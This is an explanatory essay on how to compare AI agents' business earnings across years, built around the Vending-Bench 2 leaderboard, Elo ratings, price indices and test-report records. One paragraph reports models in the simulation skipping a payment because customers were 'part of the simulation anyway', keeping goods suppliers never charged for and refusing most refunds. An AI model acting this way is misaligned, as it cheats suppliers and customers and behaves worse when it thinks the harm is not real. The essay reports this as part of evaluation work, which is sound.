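The best score has risen quickly. Sherwood News' *Gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* reported that Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478 was the best result of any model tested by then. A few months later, Futurism reported just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra led the Andon Labs leaderboard in September 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it by mid-November, according to 新智元.

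| Date | Leading model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |

The last column uses Andon Labs' estimate, which Epoch AI quotes, that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year. The estimate doesn't come from a person playing the game, but it suggests that the models still have plenty of room to improve.

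The best average gain, excluding the $500 that each agent starts with, tripled in ten months, from $4,978 to $15,015. If the simulation stayed the same, changes in the market cannot explain the increase. Luck is also a poor explanation, because the two models' averages differ by about $10,000 and Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's average a range of plus or minus $1,074.

Andon Labs also draws a straight line through the record-setting models' results, with earnings rising by $822 a month. The line fits well, but it can't show a decline because it leaves out newer models that earned less than the record. Claude Opus 5.5 finished $1,947 below Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422, according to Andon Labs, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro had made ten months earlier. Neither had any rivals, so competition can't explain their lower earnings. They may have been unlucky, worse at running this kind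 of shop, or less willing to use tactics that make money in the simulation.

### From simulated to real earnings

A threefold rise in simulated profit doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra would earn three times as much from a real vending machine in 2026 as Gemini 3 Pro would have in 2025. Real suppliers can use better models to bargain, and the owner of a nearby machine can rent GPT-6 Astra too. Even in the simulation, GPT-6 Sol earned less when it had two rivals.

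Some tactics might also be more profitable in the simulation than outside it. In one run, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were ["part of the simulation anyway"]. Andon Labs took this as a sign that the model knew it wasn't harming real people. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 refused most customer refunds. A real business that behaved like this could lose its suppliers or end up in court. But Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, so lies to suppliers do not explain its high score.

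Newer models can also become familiar with a frozen test. Claude Fable 5.2, which remembered the published description of the simulation, still finished with only $9,628. According to 新智元, it bargained weakly and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and Andon Labs thought its excessive caution only partly explained the low score. Another model might use the same knowledge better and score higher without any improvement in its general business ability.

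### Has the simulation stayed the same?

Earnings from different years are comparable only if Andon Labs kept the simulation the same. It has openly changed the test once, when it replaced the original Vending-Bench with Vending-Bench 2. The new version added the difficult suppliers and customers described earlier and simplified the scoring, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

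Older models' scores on Vending-Bench 2 do not seem to have changed. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a web summary of a 2026 leaderboard, gives Gemini 3 Pro the same $5,478 it had at launch. Claude Opus 4.6's September score of $8,017.59 matches its February score.

But an unchanged score does not prove that the simulation is unchanged. If Andon Labs had made the suppliers easier to bargain with in June and tested only new models afterward, the old scores would have stayed the same and the new ones would have risen. The agents also search the internet for suppliers, so the search results may have changed unless Andon Labs saved them. A frozen environment therefore needs a reference agent too. Andon Labs could run Gemini 3 Pro again, and a new average close to $5,478 would be good evidence that the simulation is the same.

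The leaderboard lists its scores as averages of five runs, but Andon Labs' September post has a chart labeled as showing six runs per model. Both sources give the same averages for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so one of the labels is probably wrong for those models. The difference matters little, since a sixth run would reduce the standard error by only about 9%.

The choice of average can matter more. The leaderboard offers both the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* results together and takes the *n*th root. If an agent finishes one run with $2,000 and another with $18,000, its arithmetic mean is $10,000 but its geometric mean is $6,000. An inconsistent agent could look much better in a series that uses arithmetic means.

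### Keeping the same rivals

Testers who want competition in a frozen environment can keep the rivals fixed too. They could save two older agents and have every new agent run a shop against them. Higher earnings would then show that a newer agent is better at competing with those two.

An agent that earns more against old rivals might not be better at competing in general. A developer could train it to exploit one rival's habits, such as never cutting its price on a Monday, and that skill wouldn't help against anyone else. Old rivals also become less like the ones an agent would face today. An agent might earn $9,000 against rivals from 2024 and $4,000 against rivals from 2026, and the second figure would be a better guide to what it could earn now.

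A good design would use both sets of rivals and include at least one agent that played in the previous year. This method can't link the July and September arena games because they had no model in common.

### Ratings from wins and losses

Ratings can link agents that have never met, as long as they have opponents in common. The best-known system is Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If agent A has rating *A* and agent B has rating *B*, the expected share of games that A wins is

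1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

After each game, the winner gains points and the loser gives up the same number. The winner gains more if the win was unexpected. In a money-earning test, the winner would be the agent that finished with more money.

AI testers already use such ratings for other skills. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes. Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1,271 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was rated 1,204. By the formula, that 67-point lead means Fable should win about 60% of their contests. Claude Opus 5.5 was two points behind Sonnet, far too small a gap to rank them.

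Suppose the 2025 agent beats the 2024 agent in 75% of games, and the 2026 agent beats the 2025 agent in 75% of games. A 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 191 Elo points. The 2026 agent is then 382 points ahead of the 2024 agent and should beat it 90% of the time, although the two have never played.

But that prediction assumes that strength is a single quantity, which may be wrong for shops. A single rating for each agent can't describe results that form a circle. For example, an agent that keeps its prices high might beat a cautious seller but lose to an agent that undercuts it, while the agent that undercuts loses to the cautious seller.

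The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so if every agent improves equally, all the ratings can stay the same. Testers have to fix a reference agent's rating, say at 1,000, for a rise from one year to the next to be meaningful. Ratings also don't reflect how much money an agent wins by, so one that finishes $1 ahead gets the same credit as one that finishes $10,000 ahead.

A rating should also include a date. EconoTimes noted that the 3D leaderboard did not show when Fable was evaluated, so a reader can't tell which version of the competition the model faced.

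### Correcting for prices

Adjusting earnings with a price index, as economists do with wages, accounts for inflation but not for changes in the number of rivals or the margin on each sale. At 3% inflation a year, for example, $40,000 in 2024 has the same purchasing power as about $42,400 in 2026.

An index of profit margins would make earnings from different years more comparable. If the margin per sale in a market had fallen from $5 to $2 by 2026, testers could multiply an agent's 2026 earnings by 2.5. This adjustment would be too small if the agent had also lost customers to new rivals, and too large if lower prices had brought in more buyers. Margins also depend on the agents themselves, because better agents may have pushed prices down.

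The old agent's results can also serve as an index. In the example at the start of this section, its earnings fell to a quarter of their 2024 level. Dividing the new agent's $30,000 by a quarter gives $120,000 in 2024 terms. But this is correct only if the market reduced every agent's earnings by the same proportion. If it reduced weaker agents' earnings by a larger proportion, the new agent would have earned less than $120,000 in 2024.

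AI costs need a separate index, and the available ones disagree so much that the choice can determine the result. Suppose the new agent made its $30,000 after paying $1,000 for AI. If the price of equally good AI had fallen 40% a year, Zhu's main estimate, the same work would have cost about $2,800 two years earlier, leaving the agent about $28,200. If the price had fallen 13-fold a year, as Emberson and Roodman estimate, the work would have cost $169,000 and the agent would have lost about $138,000.

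Testers could instead charge every agent the same invented price for AI every year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the instructions for the vending simulation mention a charge of $100 per million output tokens. Andon Labs says a typical run produces 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at that rate. Many agents finish with less than that, so the charge probably doesn't apply to all of those tokens. A fixed charge makes years easier to compare, but it gives an agent no credit for switching to a model that has become cheaper.

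### Using a fixed bundle of tasks

Testers can also keep the work fixed and measure how much of it each agent can do, as the Remote Labor Index does with freelance projects. No rival can take these tasks away from the agent. To express the result in money, testers add up the prices of the tasks the agent completes.

The choice of which year's prices to use also matters here. In a hypothetical bundle of 100 market reports and ten product designs, the old agent can do only the reports, while the new agent can do both. In 2024, a report sells for $50 and a design for $500. By 2026, any agent can write reports, and a report sells for $1 and a design for $400.

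| | Old agent | New agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at 2024 prices | $5,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| Value at 2026 prices | $100 | $4,100 | 41 |

Each agent does the same work in both rows. The new agent seems far more impressive at 2026 prices because the work the old agent could do has become almost worthless.

People also disagree about which tasks belong in the bundle. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, introduce 206 tasks they made with 14 specialist partners. They think other tests are wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their own test covers fields where they expect the best models to have the most impact, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but it would be a poor way to estimate how much an average business could save.

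Success on a fixed set of tasks also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capability index.

A bundle also leaves out finding customers, which was where Bottleneck Labs' agents failed.

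### What a test report should record

None of these methods recovers the new agent's true 2024 earnings. A reference agent comes closest to a fair comparison in a real market, and a frozen environment is easier to repeat. Readers can do much more with either kind of result if the testers publish the conditions along with the earnings. For a 90-day test, the record might look like this:

| Item | Invented example |
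|---|---|
| Date | 1 March to 29 May 2026 |
| Market | phone accessories for US buyers, on one retail platform |
| Rivals | 40 sellers of similar goods at the start and 55 at the end; at least 12 advertised that they used AI agents |
| AI costs | 900 million tokens, which cost $2,700 |
| Capital | $100,000, of which the agent never used more than $60,000 |
| Repeated runs | 10 runs, with results from a loss of $8,000 to a gain of $95,000 and an average gain of $30,000 |
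| Reference agent | the 2024 agent with the same tools, 10 runs in the same months, average gain of $10,000 |

The rivals are the hardest item to record, because most sellers don't disclose which software they use. Testers can at least count the competing offers and save their prices every day. A fall in the lowest price from $12 to $8 during the test would be useful evidence even if nobody knew who caused it.

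Recording AI costs in tokens as well as dollars lets later readers recalculate the bill at new prices. The capital entry should show how much the agent used, because an agent with $40,000 unused may have run out of opportunities. Testers should also list any advantages that came from the owner, such as an account with good reviews.

The list of runs has to include failures and runs that the testers stopped early. If ten copies run at the same time and sell the same product, they compete with one another. Running them one after another gives each copy a different market. Spreading the copies across several product categories, with a reference agent in each, would reduce the problem.

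These records would change how people interpret Suleyman's million-dollar test. Suppose an agent turns $100,000 into $1 million in 2027, a gain of $900,000. In 2029 a newer agent starts with the same amount and gains only $240,000, so it fails the test. If the testers also run the 2027 agent in 2029 and it gains $30,000, the newer agent has earned eight times as much in the same market, and its failure to reach $1 million is no evidence that AI has become less capable.

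The success in 2027 might also have been a fluke. At the 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with any true success rate from 2.5% to 100%. Ten successes in ten independent attempts would raise the lower limit to about 69%, but running them at the same time would require $1 million of starting capital. Even then, the result would apply only to the market of 2027.
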